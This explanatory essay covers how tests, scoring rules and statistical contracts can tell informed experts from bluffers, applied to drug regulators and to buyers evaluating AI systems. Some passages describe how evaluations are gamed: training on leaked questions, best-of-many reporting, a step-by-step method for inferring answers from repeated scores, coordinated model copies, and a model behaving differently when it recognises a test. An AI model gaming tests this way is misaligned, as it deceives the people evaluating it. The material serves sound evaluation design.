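- If only the decision-maker can recognise them, it accepts just the projects on which the adviser was wrong. The adviser is wrong half the time, so the average score is 5 and the decision-maker wins.

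Here too, winning the test can harm the public. If the adviser recommends every project, the decision-maker proves its superiority by accepting all the bad ones and rejecting all the good ones.

If the decision-maker goes first, no scoring test works, even for accepting and rejecting projects. An adviser may know that the decision-maker has just rejected a good project but cannot prove it, because nobody sees what the project would have earned. In an example from Babichenko, the decision-maker's information about each project is right 75% of the time. The decision-maker accepts the half of the projects that look good, and three quarters of those succeed. Suppose one possible adviser knows nothing and another knows what the decision-maker knows and also which rejected projects would have succeeded. The accepted projects have the same results whichever adviser is present, and the ignorant adviser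 can imitate the other's recommendations without anyone being able to show that they were guesses. Babichenko uses this example to show that even more general tests cannot identify the better-informed party if they also lead the decision-maker to make the best choices it can.

More flexible arrangements can avoid these results. When decisions are simultaneous, the public can run the test only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward good results in the others. Only 100 of the first 10,000 periods are then tests, so the long-run loss of welfare is negligible. The public can also make the chance of naming the wrong party as small as it likes. Alternatively, it could let the two parties take turns as decision-maker and compare their results, or ask both to forecast the result of the chosen option and compare their squared errors. This last method turns the problem back into a comparison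 of forecasts, which the public can check.

### Whether rival AI models count as separate experts

None of these papers covers AI models, but their assumptions suggest that two models from different vendors may not give a buyer the comparison they need. If the models were trained on much the same data, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose both give a 70% chance to events that happen half the time. The likelihood test would rate them equal, and Barreras and Riascos's contract would pay both the bonus. If the models agreed on 90% of questions, only 100 questions in a 1,000-question test could help rank them.

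Shared training data would not by itself let two uninformed models pass a calibration test. In the example, both would fail because the events happen 50% of the time, not 70%. Coordination is a more serious threat. Two copies of a program could use the same random numbers and so act as the single expert that Feinberg and Stewart warn about, without exchanging messages during the test. A vendor that entered the same model under two names could easily arrange this.

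Before relying on a comparison between models, a buyer could check how often they disagree. Agreement alone proves little, because two well-informed models would also agree. The buyer would probably learn more by comparing a model with a rival that uses different information, such as a human specialist or a simple statistical forecast, than with a second model trained on the same text.

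## Contracts that make applicants pay to be tested

A regulator judging a single product with no rival to compare it to can require a trial and make the applicant pay for it. The applicant loses that money if the product fails and earns a reward if it passes, so a company that expects to fail has a reason not to apply. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) call this arrangement a statistical contract in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*. Their main example is a drug company that knows whether its drug works and a regulator that does not.

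### When a useless drug is worth testing

Suppose a trial costs $10 million, and 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones pass it. A company can sell its drug if the drug passes, and earns nothing otherwise. The table shows the company's expected profit in millions of dollars.

| Earnings from an approved drug | Useless drug | Effective drug |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5 | 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 |
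| 1 billion | 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = 40 | 0.8 × 1,000 − 10 = 790 |

The trial is equally accurate with either prize. Only makers of effective drugs apply for the smaller prize, so every approved drug works. Everyone applies for the larger one. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, an average of 5 useless drugs pass for every 4 effective ones, so about 56% of approved drugs are useless.

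The regulator can again deter makers of useless drugs by using a stricter test. If only 0.5% of useless drugs passed, each maker would expect to lose 5 million even with a prize of 1 billion. Testing a useless drug is unprofitable if its chance of passing is at most the cost of the trial divided by the prize. That limit is 10% for the smaller prize and 1% for the larger one, so a test that 5% of useless drugs pass is stricter than necessary for the smaller prize and too lax for the larger one.

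Bates and colleagues apply this reasoning to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. They assume trials cost $50 million in total, a fairly low figure, because a bluffing company would choose cheap trials. The table shows the expected profit, in millions of dollars, from testing a placebo under three simplified standards.

| Standard | Chance that a placebo passes | Prize of 1 billion | Prize of 10 billion | Prize of 100 billion |
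|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.0625% | −49 | −44 | 13 |
| Success in one trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −45 | 0 | 450 |
| Success in at least one of two trials | 4.94% | −1 | 444 | 4,890 |

The two-trial standard deters bluffing for typical drugs but not for the most profitable ones. The loosest standard is unusual, although the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. These figures probably exaggerate the temptation to bluff because, as Bates and colleagues acknowledge, they leave out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for drugs with weak evidence.

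In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) let the company also choose how many patients to enrol and pay for each one. A company whose drug is worse than existing treatments picks the smallest trial allowed, because more patients would make a lucky result less likely. They show that no such company applies if the test's threshold is below a critical value, which in their model equals the cost of entering with the smallest trial divided by the revenue from an approved drug. Lowering the threshold further only keeps out effective drugs. Raising it lets through more drugs of both kinds, so the best choice depends on how the regulator weighs approving a bad drug against rejecting an effective one.

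Hossain and colleagues use rough public figures for cancer drugs, cardiovascular drugs and vaccines, and find that the customary 5% threshold is close to the critical one for drugs with about the median revenue. For a cancer drug with revenue of 5 billion dollars, the critical threshold is between 10% and 20%, which suggests that the 5% rule discourages companies from pursuing some effective drugs with modest sales. However, these estimates count research and development costs, which a company with an abandoned drug has already paid. Such a company would consider only the cost of further trials, and if that were 50 million dollars, the critical threshold for the same revenue would be 1%. Companies may also have adapted their prices and trials to the 5% rule, in which case the match does not show that 5% was the right choice.

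Hossain and colleagues also describe how a regulator could misread the effect of a looser test. If most effective drugs are only slightly better than existing treatments, loosening the test leads applicants to enter many that were not worth testing before. These often fail, so the failure rate among effective drugs that enter can rise even though the number of effective drugs approved also rises.

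### Rewards as e-values

A reward doesn't have to be all or nothing. The general condition for deterring bluffers uses e-values. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) presents these as an alternative to the p-values that scientists usually report. Both measure evidence against a null hypothesis, which here is the claim that the product is useless. An e-value is calculated from the test results. It is never negative, and it averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence that the product works.

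Bates and colleagues prove that a menu of contracts makes entry unprofitable for every applicant that knows its product is useless if and only if each reward, divided by the cost of entry, is an e-value. Let *C* be the cost, *R* the reward (which depends on the test results and is never negative) and *E* = *R*/*C*. The applicant's profit is *R* − *C* = *C*(*E* − 1).

1. Suppose *E* is an e-value. If the product is useless, *E* averages at most 1, so the expected profit is at most zero.
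2. Suppose the contract offers no expected profit to anyone with a useless product. The reward for such a product then averages at most *C*, so *E* averages at most 1. Since *E* is never negative, it is an e-value.

The condition has to hold for every contract in the menu, because an applicant needs only one profitable option.

If a trial costs 10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing, a prize of 200 million corresponds to an e-value of 20 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The average e-value for a useless drug is then 0.05 × 20 = 1, so 200 million is the largest prize that still deters bluffers. A prize of 1 billion corresponds to an e-value of 100 for a pass, which raises the average for a useless drug to 5.

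Other e-values give larger payouts for stronger evidence. Suppose a vendor says that its AI system diagnoses 60% of difficult cases correctly, and the null hypothesis is that it is right at most half the time. The e-value starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.2 for each correct diagnosis and by 0.8 for each wrong one. These factors are the vendor's claimed probabilities, 60% and 40%, divided by 50%. If the system is right half the time, the average e-value stays at 1, and if it does worse, the average falls with each case. After 60 correct diagnoses out of 100, the e-value is about 7.5, so a vendor that paid 1 million to enter could receive 7.5 million. After 120 out of 200, the e-value would be about 56.

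Ramdas and Wang also show how to base the reward on a p-value, the probability that a useless product would do at least as well by luck. With an entry cost of *C* and a p-value of *P*, the vendor may earn up to *C*/(2√*P*). If *C* is 10 million, the maximum reward is 50 million for a p-value of 1% and 500 million for 0.01%, but a useless product would earn only 10 million on average. A reward proportional to 1/*P* would have an infinite average, so no entry cost could deter a bluffer who cares only about expected profit.

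E-values particularly suit a regulator that doesn't know how many potential applicants have useless products. If a menu makes entry profitable for some useless product, and almost all applicants have that product, the regulator does more harm than good. A menu based on e-values prevents this whatever the mix of applicants. Bates and colleagues prove that such menus, and no others, give the regulator the best guaranteed outcome.

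They also recommend that the regulator offer every e-value at once. The applicant would propose a reward rule, and the regulator would check that its average reward for useless products is no more than the entry cost. A company that knows how well its drug works and wants to maximise its expected earnings then proposes an all-or-nothing test, whose pass rate for useless drugs equals the cost of the trial divided by the company's potential earnings. A profitable drug therefore faces a stricter test than one with a small market, and the regulator doesn't need to know the size of either market. Later proposals for regulating AI providers and for contracts for AI services rely on the same limit on the average reward.

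### Applicants who can stop when they are ahead

Results often arrive gradually, and an applicant who can watch them may stop the test when they happen to look good. If a contract pays whenever the p-value drops below 5%, the maker of a useless product who checks after every case will succeed much more than 5% of the time.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, adapt the contracts to this situation. They use e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that remain e-values no matter when the applicant stops. The diagnostic system's running product is an example. If the system is right half the time, the product behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, where no rule for when to leave brings an expected profit. Chugg and colleagues prove that a contract that pays at the end deters bluffers under every stopping rule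 if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process.

Some applicants need money before the trial ends, which a drug company might earn by starting to sell in part of the market. The regulator can't take back these interim payments if later results are bad. It also can't pay out the highest value the e-process has reached, because the peak of a fair game is, on average, higher than the starting stake. But the e-process for a useless product has at most a 1 in *a* chance of ever reaching level *a*, so the regulator can set a payment for each milestone and check how much a useless product could earn on average in total. The table shows two such schedules for an entry cost of 10 million, with payments in millions, based on simulations by Chugg and colleagues.

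| Evidence first reaches | Highest chance for a useless product | Early-weighted payment | Late-weighted payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 25% | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 8 | 64 |
| All three levels | | 28 | 70 |

Under either schedule, a useless product earns at most 10 million on average, the cost of entering. The late-weighted schedule pays far more to a product that reaches the highest level, but the applicant has to wait for the money.

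The applicant can also choose the size of its bets. The maker of a very accurate system might prefer factors of 1.4 and 0.6 to factors of 1.2 and 0.8, because its evidence would grow faster. In the simulations, the product succeeded 70% of the time and the null hypothesis was a success rate of at most 50%. If applicants valued money 0.5% less for each round of delay, several simple strategies with a fixed bet earned at least 98% of the maximum possible. The bet with the fastest long-run growth earned only 63% of the maximum under the late-weighted schedule if applicants valued money 10% less per round. An applicant that doesn't know its own success rate can estimate it from the results so far, but loses some money while it learns.

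In this model the applicant pays once at the start and nothing for additional data. Bates and colleagues' own multi-stage version allows each stage to have a cost, but the parties must fix the maximum number of stages in advance.

### A menu for applicants who are unsure

Drug companies rarely know whether a drug works before they test it. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) assumes that each applicant knows only the probability that its product works, which the principal can't see. The principal would like to use this information, because a lenient test is safer for products that are likely to be good. In one of the paper's examples, the principal accepts that up to a quarter of the products it approves may be useless. The best test for an applicant that is 70% sure of its product then passes 74% of useless products, while the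 best test for one that is 30% sure passes only 2%.

The principal cannot simply ask applicants how sure they are, since all of them would ask for the lenient test. It can offer a menu in which each test has its own reward and entry cost, such as this one:

| Test | Useless products that pass | Good products that pass | Reward | Entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5% | 80% | 100 | 30 |
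| Strict | 1% | 60% | 50 | 5 |

An applicant that is 80% sure of its product has a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 65% chance of passing the lenient test and a 48.2% chance of passing the strict one. One that is 20% sure has chances of 20% and 12.8%. Their expected profits are:

| Applicant | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% sure | 65 − 30 = 35 | 24.1 − 5 = 19.1 |
| 20% sure | 20 − 30 = −10 | 6.4 − 5 = 1.4 |

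The first applicant chooses the lenient test and the second chooses the strict one. More generally, applicants below about 15% take neither test, those between 15% and 45% take the strict test, and those above 45% take the lenient one.

Suppose there are 100 applicants of each kind and their estimates are right on average, so that 100 of the 200 products are good. If the principal offers only the lenient contract, the less confident half don't apply, and it approves an average of 64 good products and 1 useless one. If it offers only the strict contract, everyone applies, and it approves an average of 60 good products and 1 useless one. If it offers the menu, it approves an average of 76 good products and 1.8 useless ones.

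Shi and colleagues' main theorem describes every menu that leads each kind of applicant to the contract designed for it. On a graph of expected profit against the probability that the product is useless, each contract is a straight line that slopes downwards, and an applicant chooses whichever line is highest at its own probability. The theorem says that a menu separates applicants exactly when the profits they expect from their own contracts lie on a falling curve that bends upwards (in mathematical terms, a strictly convex one) and is not below zero for the least confident applicant. The principal can start from any such curve and work backwards:

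1. Choose the best test for each kind of applicant.
2. Set the reward so that the contract's line has the same slope as the curve at that applicant's probability. For the lenient contract above, the slope is −75. The two pass rates differ by 75 percentage points, so the reward is 75 ÷ 0.75 = 100.
3. Set the entry cost so that the applicant expects the profit shown by the curve. The more confident applicant expects a reward of 65 and should keep 35, so the cost is 30.

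The principal has to know each test's pass rates and the range of beliefs applicants might hold, but not how common each belief is. If the principal is unsure how good the good products are, Shi and colleagues' calculations suggest designing the menu for the weakest plausible good product. A menu designed for stronger products can let through too many useless ones.

The theorem is closely related to proper scoring rules. Choosing a contract is like reporting a probability, because each contract is a bet on whether the product works. The lenient contract brings an average profit of 50 if the product works and −25 if it doesn't, while the strict one brings 25 or −4.5. Shi and colleagues show that a separating menu creates a strictly proper scoring rule. Brier's rule bases the forecaster's pay on an outcome that everyone eventually sees, but with these contracts nobody has to find out for certain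 whether the product works. The test's known pass rates are enough to give each bet the right average profits.

### What it costs to learn applicants' beliefs

A principal that knew each applicant's belief could set the entry cost so high that the applicant barely broke even. Because the principal doesn't know these beliefs, the more confident applicant in the example keeps an expected profit of 35 and the less confident one keeps 1.4. Economists call this profit an information rent.

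A fairer comparison is with a principal that offers everyone the strict contract, which would still give the more confident applicant 19.1. The extra 15.9 is the cost of screening. Shi and colleagues prove that the principal can make this cost as small as it likes. For example, it could keep the lenient test but reduce the reward to 40 and the entry cost to 6.75. The more confident applicant would then expect 26 − 6.75 = 19.25 from the lenient test and still prefer it, while the less confident one would expect 8 − 6.75 = 1.25 and still prefer the strict test. The screening cost would fall to 19.25 − 19.1 = 0.15.

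Such small differences may not be reliable in practice. If the more confident applicant put its chance of passing the lenient test at 64% instead of 65%, it would expect 18.85 and switch to the strict one. A principal that wants applicants' choices to be informative may therefore have to pay more than the theoretical minimum.

The cost also can't be reduced to almost nothing when the market sets the reward, as it does for drugs. The principal can then adjust only the tests and the entry costs. Shi and colleagues find that, under some technical conditions, exactly one separating menu exists for a given set of tests. It works only if the tests are strict enough that a slightly looser threshold would help good products more than useless ones. In one example, no more than about 16% of useless products can pass such a test. But since buyers of the drug pay the reward, the regulator can make money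 by charging confident applicants extra for a more lenient test.

### Why the earlier impossibility does not apply

In Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem, the weather can follow any process and the expert supplies only a forecast, so an uninformed expert can protect itself by choosing its report at random. An applicant under a statistical contract can also choose a contract at random, but this doesn't change the probabilities of the test results, which depend on its product. An applicant that knows its product is useless expects to lose 25 with the lenient contract and 4.5 with the strict one, so it expects to lose 14.75 if it tosses a coin to choose between them.

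The principal also states in advance which products count as useless. The contract is designed to keep out a company that knows its drug doesn't work, even though that company is perfectly informed. Some makers of slightly useful products will stay out too. With a prize of 100 million dollars, the maker of a drug with an 8% chance of passing the 10-million-dollar trial would expect to lose 2 million.

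Because applicants pay before the test, the principal never has to collect a penalty from a company that has run out of money. Foster and Young's unskilled fund managers could imitate a skilled record by choosing bets that rarely failed, but a drug company in an honest trial can't arrange for its drug to fail only rarely.

These contracts therefore suit claims about performance, such as a system's success rate on cases the buyer draws at random. They suit forecasts of an unrestricted process less well, because the null hypothesis would have to be a benchmark such as the coin tosses in Pomatto's tests. If it rains on 70 days out of 100, a forecaster who said 70% every day gave the weather record about 3,700 times the probability it would have under coin tosses. This ratio is an e-value, so the forecaster could earn a large reward without being able to tell which days were more likely to be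 rainy.

### Mistaken beliefs, repeated trials and altered data

Bates and colleagues' guarantee covers only companies that know their product is useless. Companies that wrongly believe their product works will still apply, like the overconfident vendors in the two-vendor menu. If the makers of all 20 useless drugs in the first example were convinced that their drugs worked, they would apply even with a prize of 100 million, and about 56% of approved drugs would again be useless.

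Companies with accurate but uncertain beliefs cause less trouble. If the trial costs 10 million and the prize is 100 million, a company needs at least a 10% chance of approval to apply, which it has if it thinks its drug has at least a 7% chance of working. At most 5 percentage points of its chance of approval can come from the possibility that the drug is useless and passes by luck, so at most half of the approved drugs are useless. If only 0.5% of useless drugs could pass, the limit would be 5%. A regulator that faces uncertain applicants therefore needs a stricter test than one that faces only bluffers.

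Bates and colleagues show that risk aversion gives bluffers even more reason to stay out, but may also discourage companies with good products. Bluffing could become more attractive if managers pay for the trial with investors' money and share in the reward, because they would then bear little of the entry cost.

Repeated trials are harmless if the applicant pays the full cost of each, because every trial of a useless product loses money on average. They become profitable when repeats are cheap and the applicant can hide failures. Suppose the first trial costs 10 million, each repeat costs 1 million, and a single pass earns 100 million. Five trials then cost 14 million, and the maker of a useless drug has a 23% chance of passing at least one, so its expected profit is about 23 − 14 = 9 million.

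Ramdas and Wang explain how to combine evidence from successive trials by multiplying their e-values, even if the results of one trial determine whether anyone runs the next. An e-value of 0.5 followed by one of 8 gives 4. This works only if nobody discards a disappointing result, so the principal needs applicants to sign a register of trials before they begin.

Finally, the applicant must not be able to influence the data. Shi and colleagues assume that applicants can choose only whether to take part and under which contract. They consider this reasonable when companies register their experiments in advance or an outsider verifies the data. An AI vendor could break this assumption by training its system on the test questions. If that raised a useless system's chance of passing from 5% to 80%, the vendor would expect to earn as much from a trial as the maker of a good product. The buyer can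 make this harder by writing new questions after the vendor has submitted a fixed copy of the system.

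## What changes when the expert is a trained model

In most tests of AI systems, the tester asks questions with known answers, such as questions about past medical cases, and counts the correct replies rather than asking for forecasts. The theorem that an uninformed expert can pass any test with a deadline relies on three assumptions: any process is possible, the tester must rarely reject an honest expert, and the expert has unlimited computing power. A test of a trained model can often avoid at least one of these assumptions.

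### A hidden test set

Suppose a buyer has a large pool of tasks that represents the work the system would do. The buyer draws *n* of them at random, keeps them secret and runs a fixed model on them. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on the whole pool and *s* its score on the sample. For any margin *t*, an inequality that the statistician Hoeffding published in 1963 gives

Pr(|*s* − *a*| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nt*²).

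With 1,000 tasks, the right-hand side equals 5% when *t* = √(ln 40 ÷ 2,000) = 0.043. The score is therefore within about 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy with at least 95% probability. The margin is 13.6 points for 100 tasks and 1.4 for 10,000. The bound holds for every model but is looser than necessary for most. If the true accuracy is 90%, the usual approximation for 1,000 tasks gives a margin of only 1.9 points.

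A small sample can distinguish the two vendors in the earlier menu, whose systems succeed on 90% and 60% of jobs. If the buyer tests each system on 100 jobs and sets a pass mark of 75%, then by the one-sided version of the bound, the better system has at most a 1.1% chance of failing and the worse system has at most a 1.1% chance of passing.

Randomising doesn't help the weak vendor. A system that chooses at random between several ways of answering has their average accuracy, so if none exceeds 60%, neither does the mixture. Forecasters without expertise could pass the forecasting tests by randomising because the tester had to pass every honest expert, whatever probability they gave, including one who could say only 50%. Here the buyer can reject a system even when its vendor honestly reports 60% accuracy.

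But the vendor must commit to a minimum accuracy. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* notes that the impossibility result for finite tests holds even if everyone knows that the order of the outcomes doesn't matter. A vendor could exploit this by announcing that its accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. On 1,000 questions, that forecast gives each score from 0 to 1,000 the same probability. A tester who looks only at the score, and may reject a true forecast at most 5% of the time, could reject this forecast on only 50 of the 1,001 possible scores.

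Olszewski and Sandroni describe a similar minimum standard for forecasts. The tester considers only theories whose forecasts stay far enough from 50%, on average, whatever happens, so an expert who correctly forecasts 50% every day fails. A forecaster passes if the theory makes the data, say, 20 times as probable as coin tosses would. Given enough days, a true expert whose theory meets the standard almost always passes, and no uninformed strategy can guarantee more than a small chance of passing.

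### Leaks, repeated attempts and unrepresentative tasks

Hoeffding's bound assumes that nobody fitted the model to the sampled questions. If 40% of them leaked into the weak vendor's training data and its system now answers all of those correctly, its expected score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%. That is above the pass mark, but the system's accuracy on new questions is still 60%. A larger sample from the same leaked pool would make the buyer more confident in the inflated score.

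A vendor can also test many versions and report only the best score. If it tests 20 versions on the same 1,000 questions, the margin that covers all 20 scores at once is √(ln 800 ÷ 2,000), or 5.8 points, compared with 4.3 for a single version. For 100 versions it is 6.4. A buyer who knows how many versions the vendor tested can allow for them with a modestly wider margin, as long as the vendor chose all the versions before seeing any scores.

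Repeated attempts do much more harm when the vendor can learn from each score. Take a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a vendor that knows none of the answers:

1. The vendor submits 1,000 random answer sheets and sees the score of each.
2. It reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%. The sheets are now right on about 51.3% of the questions on average.
3. It answers each question by a majority vote of the sheets.

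The vote is right on about 79% of the questions but would be right on only half of a new set. In this case, an uninformed vendor does pass by randomising, because the scores reveal information about the answers. The buyer can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions or withholding scores until the end.

The test questions must also resemble the work the system will do. In the first section's example, the weak vendor's system succeeded on 95% of easy jobs and 25% of hard ones. If nine tenths of the test questions are easy, it scores about 88%. In use, where half the jobs are hard, it succeeds on 60%. Separate scores for easy and hard questions would reveal the problem, if the buyer can tell which questions are hard. A test score may also be a poor guide to a model's behaviour in use if the model can recognise the test and behaves differently during it.

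### Forecasts after imagined histories

A hidden test set requires known answers, which don't exist for next year's elections or prices. If the tester asks about past events instead, the model's training data may have contained the outcomes. The impossibility results still apply to genuine forecasts of an unrestricted process, but a trained model gives the tester one new advantage.

Olszewski and Sandroni showed that a test can resist manipulation only if it uses forecasts for histories that never happened. A tester can get these forecasts from a frozen model, whose internal numbers no longer change, by copying it, resetting it and asking for a forecast after any imagined history. Their theorems are about forecasters in general, so applying them to trained models is an inference.

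For example, the test based on runs of rain needs the probability that the forecaster's theory gives to a long run of rainy days. The tester can ask the model for the chance of rain after no rainy days, after one, after two and so on, then multiply the answers.

Several practical limits remain:

- A complete theory of 30 days of rain or dry weather contains forecasts for more than a billion histories, so the tester has to choose which to ask about.
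- A model that forecasts from news reports needs imagined news as well as imagined outcomes, and its answers may depend on how the tester writes them.
- A frozen model goes out of date. If the vendor retrains it every month, the tester has examined a forecaster that no longer exists.
- A vendor may refuse to hand over a copy. If the model runs on the vendor's own computers, the tester can't be sure that it stays the same from one question to the next.

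A copy also doesn't prevent an uninformed expert from delaying rejection beyond any date chosen in advance.

### Processes that a forecaster can learn

A tester can do better if a forecaster could eventually learn the process from data. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) require the expert to name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, which the tester then checks. They prove that an expert who knows the process will pass and that an uninformed expert cannot manipulate the test. No such test is possible for unrestricted theories.

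Naming the date is difficult without knowing the process. Suppose an uninformed expert promises that 200 days of data will be enough for a sharp forecast of how often it will rain over the next century. If wet and dry spells last for years, the expert may have seen only one spell and not know how common the other kind is. An informed expert knows how long the spells last and can choose the date accordingly.

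According to a 2007 talk summary from the Technion, the class of processes includes Markov processes, exchangeable processes and everything used in Bayesian statistics. Yet finite tests fail when the tester allows only exchangeable processes, a small part of this class. Pomatto explains that a subset of a testable class need not be testable. A larger class gives an informed expert more theories to choose from, but an uninformed expert can also be wrong in more ways.

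This kind of test might suit an AI system that adapts to a client's records. The vendor could state in advance how many months of data the system needs and how precise its forecasts will then be. The client would still need reason to believe that its business follows a learnable process. Even an informed vendor could fail the test if the market changed suddenly.

### Forecasters with limited computing power

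Sandroni's proof shows that there are forecasts an uninformed expert could use to pass a test, but it doesn't show that anyone could compute them. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) constructs tests for which computing such forecasts would be extremely hard.

One of their tests treats rainy and dry days as ones and zeros. The earlier days encode a number, and the later days encode a list of its possible factors. The tester rejects the forecaster only if the list is the number's correct prime factorisation and the forecaster, after seeing the number, gave that list less than, say, a 5% chance. A true expert gives the correct list its true chance, so they fail only if that chance is below 5% and the list appears anyway, which happens less than 5% of the time.

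An uninformed expert could face any number, so to pass the test, its forecasts must give the correct factors of each one at least a 5% chance. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing lists of factors at random from these forecasts and checking each one, which would take about 20 attempts on average. Fortnow and Vohra conclude that any expert able to pass this test without knowledge could also factor large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on ordinary computers. The test itself is quick to run. A second test requires the expert to solve problems at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

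Another of their results concerns a tester with more computing power than the forecaster. The tester runs the forecasting program on imagined weather and notes the outcome it gives the lower probability each day. The program gives five such days in a row a probability of at most 1/32, or about 3%. If the real weather follows that sequence, the tester rejects any forecaster who gave it less than a 5% chance. A true expert rarely fails this test, but the program is certain to fail if the sequence occurs. A tester with a copy of a trained model could find such a sequence, though the weather would probably not follow it.

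These results offer little protection in ordinary use because they depend on data that contain the factors of numbers, and real weather data don't. Common tests can also be easy to pass without knowledge. *Expressible inspections* (2013) reports that researchers have found efficient strategies for passing every calibration test this way, and the forecaster with two tallies needed only simple arithmetic.

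Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, prove that if an efficient algorithm generates the outcomes, an efficient forecaster with no knowledge can pass every efficient test that reliably passes true experts. The difficulty of computing forecasts therefore helps the tester only if the process generating the outcomes also involves something hard to compute.

In *Efficient Testing of Forecasts*, Chang and Lyuu (2007) consider a forecaster that picks one deterministic program at random and uses it for all its forecasts, much as a vendor might choose one model and freeze it. They show that Sandroni's theorem requires a more powerful forecaster, so this one cannot pass every test the theorem covers without knowledge. They also show that the theorem no longer applies if the forecaster doesn't know in advance how long the test will last, so a buyer of a frozen model could benefit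 from keeping the end date secret.

### Predictions that tests cannot tell from reality

A buyer may care less about whether a model's probabilities are correct than about whether anyone could detect its errors. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a formal standard. For example, a model might predict each patient's chance of surviving for five years. A computer can then draw a simulated outcome for each patient from that prediction, so that a patient given a 70% chance survives in about 70% of simulations. The model is outcome indistinguishable, for a given set of tests and a tolerance ε, if each test's probabilities of accepting real and simulated cases differ by at most ε.

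Suppose half of the patients are over 70, and 40% of them survive, compared with 80% of the younger patients. A model that predicts 60% for everyone is calibrated, because 60% of all patients survive. A test that accepts a case if the patient is over 70 and survives would accept 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of real cases and 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of simulated ones. The gap is 10 percentage points, so the model fails if ε is 5%.

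Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to the model:

| What the tests can use | What the model must achieve |
|---|---|
| Patients and outcomes | Correct average predictions in every group that the tests can pick out |
| Also the model's prediction for each patient | Calibration within every such group |
| Also the model's answers about any other patient | Indistinguishability even when tests compare its answers across patients |
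| Also the model's code | Indistinguishability even when tests examine how it works |

A developer can build a model that meets the standard by finding a test the model fails, correcting the model and repeating. Dwork and colleagues prove that this process ends after a limited number of corrections. At the first two levels, the finished model need not be much more complex than the tests. At the third, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, there are some sets of quick tests that no quick model can pass. These tests use the model's answers to easier questions to check its answers to harder ones, which are too hard for the tests to compute on their own.

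Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors should at least be able to query a model freely, because a list of its past predictions allows only much weaker tests. A frozen copy offers a similar advantage in forecasting, although the mathematics is different.

A model can pass these tests without being close to the truth. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can tell which are which. A model that predicts 50% for everyone is then outcome indistinguishable, meaning that no efficient test in the set could use the recorded outcomes to refute it. An expert who could identify the two groups would be far more valuable. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) surveys calibration in terms of indistinguishability, starting from the question of what a predicted probability means when we can observe only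 outcomes.

Dwork and colleagues assume that patients come from a fixed population. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops this assumption and gives an efficient method for passing an infinite set of tests, whatever the data turn out to be. In one example, a forecaster predicts each day's rainfall in all 50 US states. The tests check whether the forecast averages are right and whether the forecasts capture how rainfall in one state relates to rainfall in another, given simple combinations of weather measurements. If the rainfall, the measurements and the weights in the test are all scaled to a length of at most 1, the average error on a check of one state's rainfall is at most about 0.07 after 10,000 days and 0.007 after a million.

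The method requires no knowledge of how weather works. Like Foster and Vohra's calibrated forecaster, it chooses predictions that will look good in hindsight. So if a vendor knows the set of tests in advance, passing them is weak evidence that the vendor understands the process. The forecasts may still be useful. Farina and Perdomo point to earlier findings that models of this kind also keep losses low for many decision-makers at once. That may be enough for a buyer whose decisions depend only on the properties that the tests check.

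### No failures in *n* trials

A claim that a system never causes a particular harm, such as revealing private data, needs a different calculation. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

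After 1,000 trials with no observed failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, much tighter than the 3.9% that Hoeffding's bound would give. But at that rate, a system that handles 10 million requests a day could fail 30,000 times daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials with no failures. In general, the limit after *n* trials is about 3/*n* if there are no failures and 4.7/*n* if there is one. If the tester notices only half of all failures, the limit when none are observed doubles to 6/*n*.

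The same evidence can determine the reward in a statistical contract. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the system fails at least once in 1,000 trials on average. The e-value starts at 1, is multiplied by 1/0.999 after each successful trial and drops to zero after a failure. After 3,000 trials without a failure, it is about 20, so a vendor that paid 1 million to enter could receive 20 million.

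The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the system's actual use. Attackers look for inputs that cause harm, so a failure that random requests would trigger once in a billion times may happen every day once someone finds the right wording. Testers therefore need to search for such inputs too, but finding none doesn't give a limit of 3/*n* on the failure rate, because the inputs they tried aren't a random sample of those the system will receive.

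| Claim | Results that apply | What the buyer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a certain accuracy on a fixed task | Hoeffding's bound, with a hidden random sample | Its accuracy to within about 4.3 points from 1,000 items, if none have leaked and they resemble the work |
| The system forecasts one-off events well | The impossibility theorems if any process is possible; likelihood tests and tests of learnable theories if the buyer can restrict the process | Whether it beats a benchmark or a rival over many events, but very little from one event |
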